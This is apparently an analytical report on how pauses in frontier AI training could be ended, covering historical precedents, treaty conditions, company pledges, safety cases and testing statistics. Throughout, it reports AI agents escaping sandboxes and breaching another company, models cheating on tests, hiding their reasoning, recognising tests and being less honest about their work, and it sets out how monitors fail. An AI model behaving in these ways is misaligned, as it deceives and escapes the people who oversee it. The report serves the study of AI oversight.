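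| Halt | Work set | Who did it | Who declared it done | Length of halt | Did the declaration hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Evaluate hazards or find ways to contain them; write guidelines | Molecular biologists, then NIH | Scientists at Asilomar, by show of hands; NIH adopted their rules | About 7 months; final guidelines 16 months later | Yes on safety; outsiders contested the scientists' authority |
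| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Assess risks and benefits; adopt a policy | A consultancy, an advisory board and HHS | HHS and NIH, by adopting a review framework | 38 months | Not for long: a new suspension began in 2025 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Fix seven listed safety issues; retrain pilots | Boeing and the airlines, under FAA review | The FAA, then other regulators separately | 20 months in the US; longer elsewhere | Apparently yes for MCAS; a manufacturing fault grounded some aircraft in 2024 |
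| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Negotiate a verifiable test ban | Diplomats and technical experts | Nobody | About 34 months | No declaration; the Soviet Union resumed testing |

### Which features carry over to AI

The grounding of the 737 MAX involved a list of faults, a regulator with legal power and a restart that depended on inspection, which makes it an appealing model for an AI pause. Security repairs at AI companies resemble it. After OpenAI's agents reached the internet in September 2026, the company could identify the flaws, fix them and test the result. But the FAA's list depended on knowing what had caused the crashes, which engineers could do by tracing the error from the sensor through the software to the tail of the aircraft.

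The Berg letter's concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", whereas AI developers have already seen models deceive people, cheat on tests and hack other companies. But they usually can't trace this behaviour to a cause inside the model. Retraining a model until it stops cheating on a test may remove the tendency to cheat, or only the kinds of cheating that the test detects. An inspector could tick cheating off a list of problems without knowing which had happened.

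Aircraft and bacteria are also easier to test before a restart than frontier models are. Boeing could fly the repaired 737 without passengers, and an aircraft handles the same way whether or not the flight is a test. Microbiologists could measure how well a weakened strain survived, and other laboratories could repeat the measurement. For one of its stricter levels of biological containment, NIH required that only about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. No comparable figure exists for whether a frontier model will behave well in use, and one is hard to obtain because models that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

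The Berg letter's second route, resuming under containment before anyone understands the hazard, applies only partly to AI. Biologists made an organism safer by weakening it, and the weakened organism could still copy DNA. A developer who weakened a frontier model in the same way would lose the capabilities that training was meant to produce. AI containment therefore depends mostly on the computers and monitoring around the model, which have to hold against systems that get better at finding ways out with each generation.

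The gradual restart of recombinant DNA research is a much better model for AI. Regulators could sort training runs by risk, allow the least dangerous first under strict rules, and loosen the rules as evidence comes in. The loosening may be slow. Scientists restarted most recombinant DNA work after seven months but waited almost four more years for substantially easier rules.

In both biological cases, most of the money came from one source. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and the US government could stop gain-of-function experiments in many laboratories by not funding them. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so no government could halt it by withholding funds. NIH had little power over companies in the 1970s either, but few of them used recombinant DNA then, and Berg and colleagues could write that the techniques had no practical application yet.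 Frontier AI, by contrast, already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing's race to catch up with Airbus. This is broadly right, though the molecular biologists were fiercely competitive too. They probably found it easier to stop because the halt was short, everyone joined it and nobody's company depended on the results. A government could compel a halt by law, as the FAA did when it barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX. But the FAA could not ground the plane in Europe or China, and an American AI regulator could not stop training there.

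Foreign regulators could wait safely because an aircraft cleared by the FAA still needed their permission to enter their airspace. A frontier model trained in one country may do harm in another that never approved it. If one government certified that training was safe to resume and a second disagreed, the second could keep its own developers paused but would still bear some of the risk.

For a pause between rival countries, the nuclear test moratorium is a closer precedent than the other three. It lasted almost three years without inspectors, but training runs are easier to hide than large nuclear explosions. Weapons work also continued during the moratorium, just as algorithm research could continue during a halt on large training runs.

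## Conditions for ending a pause

The nuclear test moratorium ended without anyone finding that it had achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed later agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a party may leave early, and none has criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has met its goal. An AI pause is supposed to end once training is safe enough, so its drafters would need to write such criteria themselves.

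### How existing treaties end

Several arms control treaties let a party withdraw, after giving notice, if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It gave six months' notice in December 2001, and President Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article X of that treaty requires three months' notice. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

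The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to a limit on AI training, because it set numerical limits on a technology that was still advancing. Under Article XXIII, it stayed in force until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired on the earliest possible date. The notice came less than thirteen years after the signing, although Finke writes that it came at the end of a 24-year period.

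Other treaties run for a fixed term. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted ten years plus one five-year extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 when the extension ended, regardless of whether either country still considered the limits necessary.

These treaties lack a test of success because their parties mostly wanted to hold back a danger for as long as it existed. A ban on biological weapons would make little sense if it specified when countries could start building them again. Precedent therefore favours time limits and withdrawal clauses partly because nobody has had much reason to try anything else, whereas developers who pause AI training intend to resume it.

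### Four tests of a condition

Finke works through an example in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would. Meeting a condition would raise the cap by a step. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. He judges possible conditions by four tests:

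- Accuracy: whether the condition captures the true level of risk, even when companies or governments are trying to get a particular result.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that developers have met the condition, using evidence that all signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- Precedent: whether earlier agreements have used a similar condition successfully.

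The more accurately a condition for ending a pause measures what the signatories care about, the harder it usually is to verify. A five-year time limit is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Requiring that developers can keep the next model under control is much closer to what the signatories want to know, but two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same evidence meets that condition. Drafters can make the condition easier to check by narrowing it, for example to a limit on how often paid attackers get past a model's safeguards. Developers would then work on defeating those attackers, whether or not the model became safer in other ways. The signatories may also disagree about what the condition should measure, since one government may worry most about losing control of AI and another about unemployment.

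Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That is far from how the US government behaved in 2026, although any government willing to agree to a pause would presumably be more worried. Verifiability still seems too low at third. If rival governments cannot verify a condition, each will interpret the evidence to suit itself, and they might never agree on whether even a very accurate condition has been met.

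### Seven types of condition

An agreement could omit any condition for relaxing its limits, which would suit people who think that nobody should ever develop certain capabilities. The parties could still end it by unanimous consent under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but a country that gains from the halt, perhaps because it is behind in AI, could refuse however safe training had become. A party might also try to leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this could include a non-signatory coming close to more advanced AI than the signatories have. But the Convention excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and they could hardly claim that this one was unforeseen.

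With a fixed time limit, the agreement expires on a set date unless the signatories vote to extend it. Developers who expect no extension can spend the last year preparing much larger training runs, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Finke grades this type of condition High for verifiability and precedent but Low for accuracy.

A clause on extraordinary events lets one government withdraw without ending the agreement for the others. This protects sovereignty, but the government that wants to leave also decides whether its reason is good enough, and that government could describe almost any advance by a rival as extraordinary.

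The signatories could instead relax the cap when AI causes few or no harmful incidents. Existing models would stay in use during the pause, so incidents could still occur and be counted. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and a developer who wanted it lifted could hide them.

Another possible condition is the creation of a global AI project, which the signatories would monitor together. The people running it could spend more on safety without worrying that a competitor would overtake them, while everyone outside the project stayed under the cap. Finke grades this condition High for verifiability because it is easy to see whether such a project exists. But its existence would not show that its next training run was safe, so the project would need conditions of its own. If the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the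 cap in place by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the condition most people probably have in mind when they support a pause. The signatories would relax the cap once safety research and society's defences had advanced far enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the agreement. Governments could also require a particular result, such as a capable model that withstands determined attackers, a complete explanation of what produces its outputs, or a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. Developers could train for whichever test the governments chose, and a council would be open to fights over its membership. Progress in preparedness is the only type of condition that Finke grades High for accuracy.

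Finally, the signatories could put the cap in place immediately and write the conditions for relaxing it later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed countries mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would differ by imposing the restrictions first and putting off only the conditions for lifting them. Anyone who would benefit from having no conditions could stall the drafting. Finke does not grade this type for accuracy or verifiability, since both depend on what the signatories eventually write.

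Finke's grades are as follows, with the tests in his order of importance:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Few or no incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
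| Preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for an agreement with no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

### Two grades that look too generous

Both grades for an absence of incidents seem too high. Finke himself doubts that a quiet period under the cap shows that training without it would be safe. Incidents come from models already in use, while the decision concerns models that nobody has trained yet. The count also depends on how much people use AI. If use doubles while the harm per use falls by a third, incidents still rise by a third.

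Counting incidents is also difficult. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the signatories required zero incidents, the pause would not end soon, so they would have to agree on which incidents count and whether to blame the model, its developer or its user. They would also depend on companies to report what happens inside their own systems. Fairer grades would be Low for accuracy and Medium for verifiability.

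Progress in preparedness deserves its High grade for accuracy as a goal, but the grade is harder to justify for the specific conditions Finke sketches. In one test he describes, people with a strong incentive to succeed spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every case within five days. A condition requiring 3,000 hours without a complete failure would have let training resume even though the safeguards could be beaten.

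A council of experts could have waited for the public challenge and made a better judgement, but governments would have found that judgement much harder to verify. Preparedness rates well on both criteria because it combines the council's accuracy with the verifiability of the attack test. Governments would have to choose between accuracy and verifiability, or find a way to combine them.

### Five years to write the conditions

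Nobody has yet written a good preparedness condition, so Finke combines three of the other types. His agreement would last five years, during which the signatories would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. A government could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

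The organisation could propose conditions, but the signatories would have to accept them. Finke thinks this would guard against conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. He also suggests that if unanimity looks unrealistic, a named group of signatories could decide instead.

The main problem is that training would restart much faster if the talks failed than if they succeeded. If the signatories agree on conditions, the cap rises in steps as developers meet them. If they agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the cap disappears all at once, after five years in which developers have been improving their algorithms and probably accumulating chips. A government that wants to resume training could therefore reject every draft and refuse an extension, without having to show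 that resuming was safe.

The signatories could fix this by keeping the cap in force until they agreed on conditions for ending it. But then a government that wanted to keep the halt could reject every draft, and other governments would be less willing to sign. A better compromise might be to let the cap rise slowly on a published schedule if the talks fail. Developers could then resume larger runs eventually, but no government could get the whole cap lifted by refusing to agree.

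Finke bases the four months' notice on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins construction. The signatories should be free to train again before it can catch up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four. A four-month notice period is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

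This calculation assumes that the signatories notice the construction immediately. If they discover it two months into a four-month build and then give notice, the outsider will have its data centre two months before the signatories are free to exceed the cap. Faster construction would widen that gap. However, the outsider would still need months to train a model, and the signatories would already have data centres of their own.

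The withdrawal clause also makes the agreement less firm than its five-year term suggests, because a government is only ever committed for the next four months. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no signatory could leave before the end of 1936.

### Pauses triggered by a capability threshold

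Under a conditional pause, developers stop training only when a model reaches a stated capability threshold, and they resume once they have adequate safeguards for that capability. Suppose a regulator worries about models that can copy themselves to other computers and acquire resources without help. It could require a developer to stop when a model completes 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability. The developer could resume training after showing good evidence that the model would not escape in this way.

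The pause's main attraction is that its design includes the conditions for ending it. The danger that triggers the pause largely determines the work needed to end it, so supporters do not have to argue again about what the pause was for. Developers can also begin that work before their models reach the threshold, and if they finish early enough, they may not have to pause at all. This gives them a commercial reason to invest in safety.

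Supporters of conditional pauses, like those of a surgical pause, want researchers to have more capable models to study. They also expect more political will for a long pause once the danger is visible. It is also easier to get companies to accept a rule about models they have not built than to make them stop what they are already doing. But a conditional pause is harder to explain than a general halt and easier to game, and it may start too late if the tests miss a dangerous capability. That risk has grown since supporters made these arguments in 2023, because frontier models now often detect that they are being tested.

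*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extended the idea to several developers at once. In this scheme, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The first developer then contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. All the developers resume when they reach certain safety thresholds.

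Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results and pause under public pressure. Each one decides for itself when to resume.
- Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with financial penalties and decide together when to resume. A company could still break the contract and pay.
- With a mutual auditor, the same outside organisation tests every participant's models, and nobody resumes without its permission.
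- Under a legal requirement, a regulator enforces the pause and decides when it ends, on the auditor's recommendation.

They consider the mutual auditor the most promising option in the near term and eventually want a legal requirement. They like the voluntary version least, though it is the easiest to start. The halts of 2026 mostly resembled the voluntary version, except that one company's halt did not make its rivals stop similar work.

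Antitrust law is an obstacle because competitors who agree to stop work may be illegally restricting competition. Alaga and Schuett think an auditor or industry body could help by dealing with each company separately. A developer that is ahead could also abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that is behind might do the same to catch up. Public test methods and protection for whistleblowers would make such abuse riskier.

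But the scheme has the same gap as Finke's agreement. Alaga and Schuett do not define the danger threshold, the safety threshold or what makes two models similar. They suggest a stricter test for resuming than for stopping, so that a developer cannot restart just because its model now barely passes. They also expect the decision-maker to need discretion. Even with a built-in exit that specifies which problem developers must solve, someone still has to judge whether they have solved it.

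### What competition did to Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known conditional pause a company had imposed on itself. The first version, from September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The pause would have ended when the safeguards were ready.

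In February 2026 the company replaced this general pledge with much narrower ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

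- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

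Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead resembles the surgical pause from the 2023 debate. A rival can end the delay by catching up, even if Anthropic hasn't made its model safe. The other promise requires Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' safeguards. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections or won't reveal them.

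Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises did not cover. These statements allow halts such as the training delay Anthropic announced in November, but they set no conditions for starting or ending one.

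Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old pledge also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

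Karnofsky also describes a large grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in this zone would appear to be raising a false alarm, while some competitors would see an opportunity.

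To end a pause, Anthropic would have needed the safeguards for the higher levels, which seemed to include protecting model weights from hackers backed by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or put so much into security that the effect was similar. Even a pause with a clear exit condition can therefore be too long for a company to accept if its rivals don't pause.

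Critics think Anthropic dropped a promise when keeping it became burdensome. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, especially if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving a different impression.

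He also predicts that a policy like this will not lead any frontier company to pause alone for a significant time. OpenAI paused in August partly because of its own danger levels, but that is at best a partial counterexample because the pause lasted only two weeks.

Karnofsky's argument is strong against relying on one company to stop by itself, but weaker against a conditional pause that binds every developer, because such a pause would remove most of the fear of falling behind. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Even then, a pause would cost developers revenue, so they would still have a reason to find that their models were just below the threshold, or that their safeguards were just good enough to restart.

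## How to test whether the safety work is finished

Whoever ends a pause because the safety work is done needs evidence that it is done. Companies and researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence: a safety milestone that developers must reach before they pass a shared limit on capability, a written argument that a training run is safe enough to continue, behavioural test results, and an explanation or proof of what happens inside a model. All of these are easier to produce for an existing model than for the one developers want to train next.

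### A capability limit with a milestone attached

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, or loss. This measures how badly a model predicts data it did not see in training, so a lower score is better. The model works through the data one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

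log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one, and so on. A perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean). OpenAI's figures pair small changes in this number with large changes in ability:

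| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | More transformative abilities, though nobody knows which |

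Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first perplexity limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on another limit and milestone. A perplexity limit is more practical than one based on dangerous capabilities, because engineers can watch perplexity fall during pretraining and stop before later training brings out the model's capabilities. Perplexity also reflects progress that a cap on computing power misses. In comments that Zvi collected, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

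But Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for instance, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted the entire development of reasoning models. A developer that reached a new limit could keep improving its model through RL in the same way.

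Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 0.73, a difference almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing by the text's length in bytes rather than tokens. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores only because both companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data.

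That data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. An industry standard would need more varied data, which somebody would have to keep secret because a developer could lower its model's score by training on it.

It's also unclear what a given score means. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to the news site PYMNTS. No one knows the lowest possible score either, since some of the data is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If so, regulators who moved the limit by the same amount each time would permit larger leaps each time. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is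 an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts this.

Perplexity could still be a useful signal for when to stop. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to build limits around. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined the milestone, which is the only thing that could show that safety work is finished. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

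Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, narrow this down slightly in a follow-up post. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why. But they give no figure for the first limit and no way to enforce it, and they accept that interpreting any such standard will take some judgement.

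A concrete criterion might be that a monitor that can't see the written reasoning must catch 99% of the sabotage attempts an outside team stages, while interrupting no more than one honest job in a thousand. Neither post gives a criterion this specific, and there may be little time to develop one. Since GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, nearly all of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 happened within about a year. At that rate, models would reach 0.70 about five months later.

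### Safety cases

A safety case is a more direct way to show that training can continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing models as well as deploying them, and defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a reviewer can judge the argument.

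OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the guidelines ask developers to do:

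- avoid rewarding models for cheating, and clean up the training tasks using both AI agents and manual review
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks progress
- hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to evade monitoring
- attack the sandboxes using saved versions of the model in training
- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them
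- run live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause the affected run

A reviewer can check most of these precautions one by one, but the safety case also needs an argument that together they are enough. Zvi doesn't know whether they would be, but thinks that fully implementing them would be a huge advance on current practice (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

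The September guidelines cover only RL, where developers can stop partway and examine the model they have. If a pause has halted pretraining, the developer has no new model to examine before the restart. In its safety case, the developer would have to predict how the model will behave, or show that the safeguards will work even if the prediction is wrong.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, will examine in an assessment OpenAI agreed to in November. A developer could combine them into a safety case that continuing the training run carries no unacceptable risk of the model secretly working against its developers. The developer would argue that training gave the model no reason to do this, determined testers could not get it to, it has not done so in actual use, and monitors would have noticed if it had.

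| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, and records of changes during the run | Reviewers overlook a task in which cheating paid |
| Strong tests and staged attacks do not elicit subversion | Results from the developer and from independent testers | The model recognises the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | The monitors missed an attempt |
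| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Staged attempts with the monitors running | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

Clean test results and a clean record of internal use are weak evidence if the monitors would have missed a real attempt. Most of this case therefore depends on detection, so a reviewer with limited time should start there.

### How many clean tests are enough

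Much of the evidence in a safety case will be tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n trials would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound.

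A thousand clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Even that rate may be too high for a popular model, which would fail ten times a day if it ran ten million times a day. Ten daily failures would be tolerable if the model were only exaggerating how much work it had finished, but not if it were trying to break into other companies' computers.

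A large company could run three million short tests, but if each test took three days, as some tests of independent work would, running 10,000 at a time would take 900 days. A single failure among the three million would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. If the developer then retrained the model to fix that failure, strictly speaking it would have a different model and would have to start counting again.

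The trials also have to be independent. In the worst case, three million tests made by rewording 1,000 scenarios might provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests. The upper bound would then be 0.3%, three thousand times the target.

Monitoring can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a regulator will accept one undetected failure in a million runs. The developer could show that the model fails at most once in 10,000 runs, which takes 30,000 clean trials, and that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures, which takes 300 staged failures without a miss. These 30,300 trials would replace the three million needed without a monitor, although overall confidence would fall to about 90% because either bound could be wrong. But this only works if real failures are as easy to catch as staged ones. A deceptive model might misbehave only where the monitor was weak, and the true miss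 rate could then be far higher than 1%.

Published incidents don't provide a failure rate either. OpenAI released six reports of misaligned behaviour in September but told readers not to treat them as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). To calculate a rate, a reviewer would also need to know how many runs OpenAI had examined and how many failures its monitors had missed.

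Behavioural tests are much better at showing that a model is not ready than at showing that it is. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and too willing to push ahead without permission. A company doesn't need millions of trials to find common failures. But matching the previous model is a weak standard for ending a pause, because the previous model may also have failed too often.

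### Why trials may not resemble use

The 3/n rule describes failures in use only if the trials resemble use. OpenAI's tests missed failures of its long-running model that arose partly because models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A short test would be unlikely to reveal this problem. When OpenAI improved its model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use.

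A model that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra does about half the time, is harder to test. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, only half of three million clean trials are informative, and the upper bound doubles to two in a million. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical. Tests of the most dangerous behaviour are probably the easiest to recognise, since few real jobs give an agent a chance to steal its own weights. If the model recognises all of those tests, its good behaviour in them is no evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity.

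Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of when they are being tested or trained. OpenAI's proposed blocking thresholds would at least stop developers from relying on tests that their models usually recognise. But a developer may have to read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it recognised a test, and that reasoning is becoming less reliable.

The outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some reassurance, because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will find it harder to hide a plan there. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that lower perplexity and some changes to a model's architecture improved its ability to reason without writing anything down, and that RL and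 training on model-generated data could increase its control over what it writes. The researchers concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

According to Inc. Russia, the November study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. This strengthens the case for Pachocki's type of limit. The fall in perplexity that brings new abilities also weakens the main tool for monitoring how models use them, so developers have good reason to find a replacement before going further.

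But unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning are only indirect signs of how easy a model is to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in separate trials, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, and it's easier to monitor. But it takes more computing power to run, so companies may not choose it unless an exit condition or a law requires them to.

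Developers can also test a monitor by giving it misbehaviour to catch. OpenAI took a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. The company later replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face.

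A replay shows that a monitor would have caught an old attack, but the agents in a recording cannot respond to the new monitor. OpenAI's September escape was a better test because it was real. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Outside attackers are another good test because they can look for weaknesses the developer has not thought of. METR and Redwood found their exploit in three weeks at OpenAI with only one researcher each, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

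### Interpretability and proof

Interpretability could avoid some of these problems, because a reviewer would examine what produces a model's behaviour instead of waiting to see how it behaves. To show that a model is safe, researchers would have to identify the mechanisms behind its important decisions, show that they had not missed any, and correctly predict what it would do in situations nobody had tried. The second requirement is probably the hardest, because a model could have a good mechanism for answering honestly and another that overrides it in rare circumstances.

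Current tools do much less than this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI runs to inspect a model's internal activity at every token and send possible problems to automated investigators. These can help catch misbehaviour as it happens, but a model that triggers no alert may still have a harmful goal. In November OpenAI brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, mainly to help its staff monitor and debug training runs. Debugging is a sensible use of current methods, but certifying that a model is safe would require much more.

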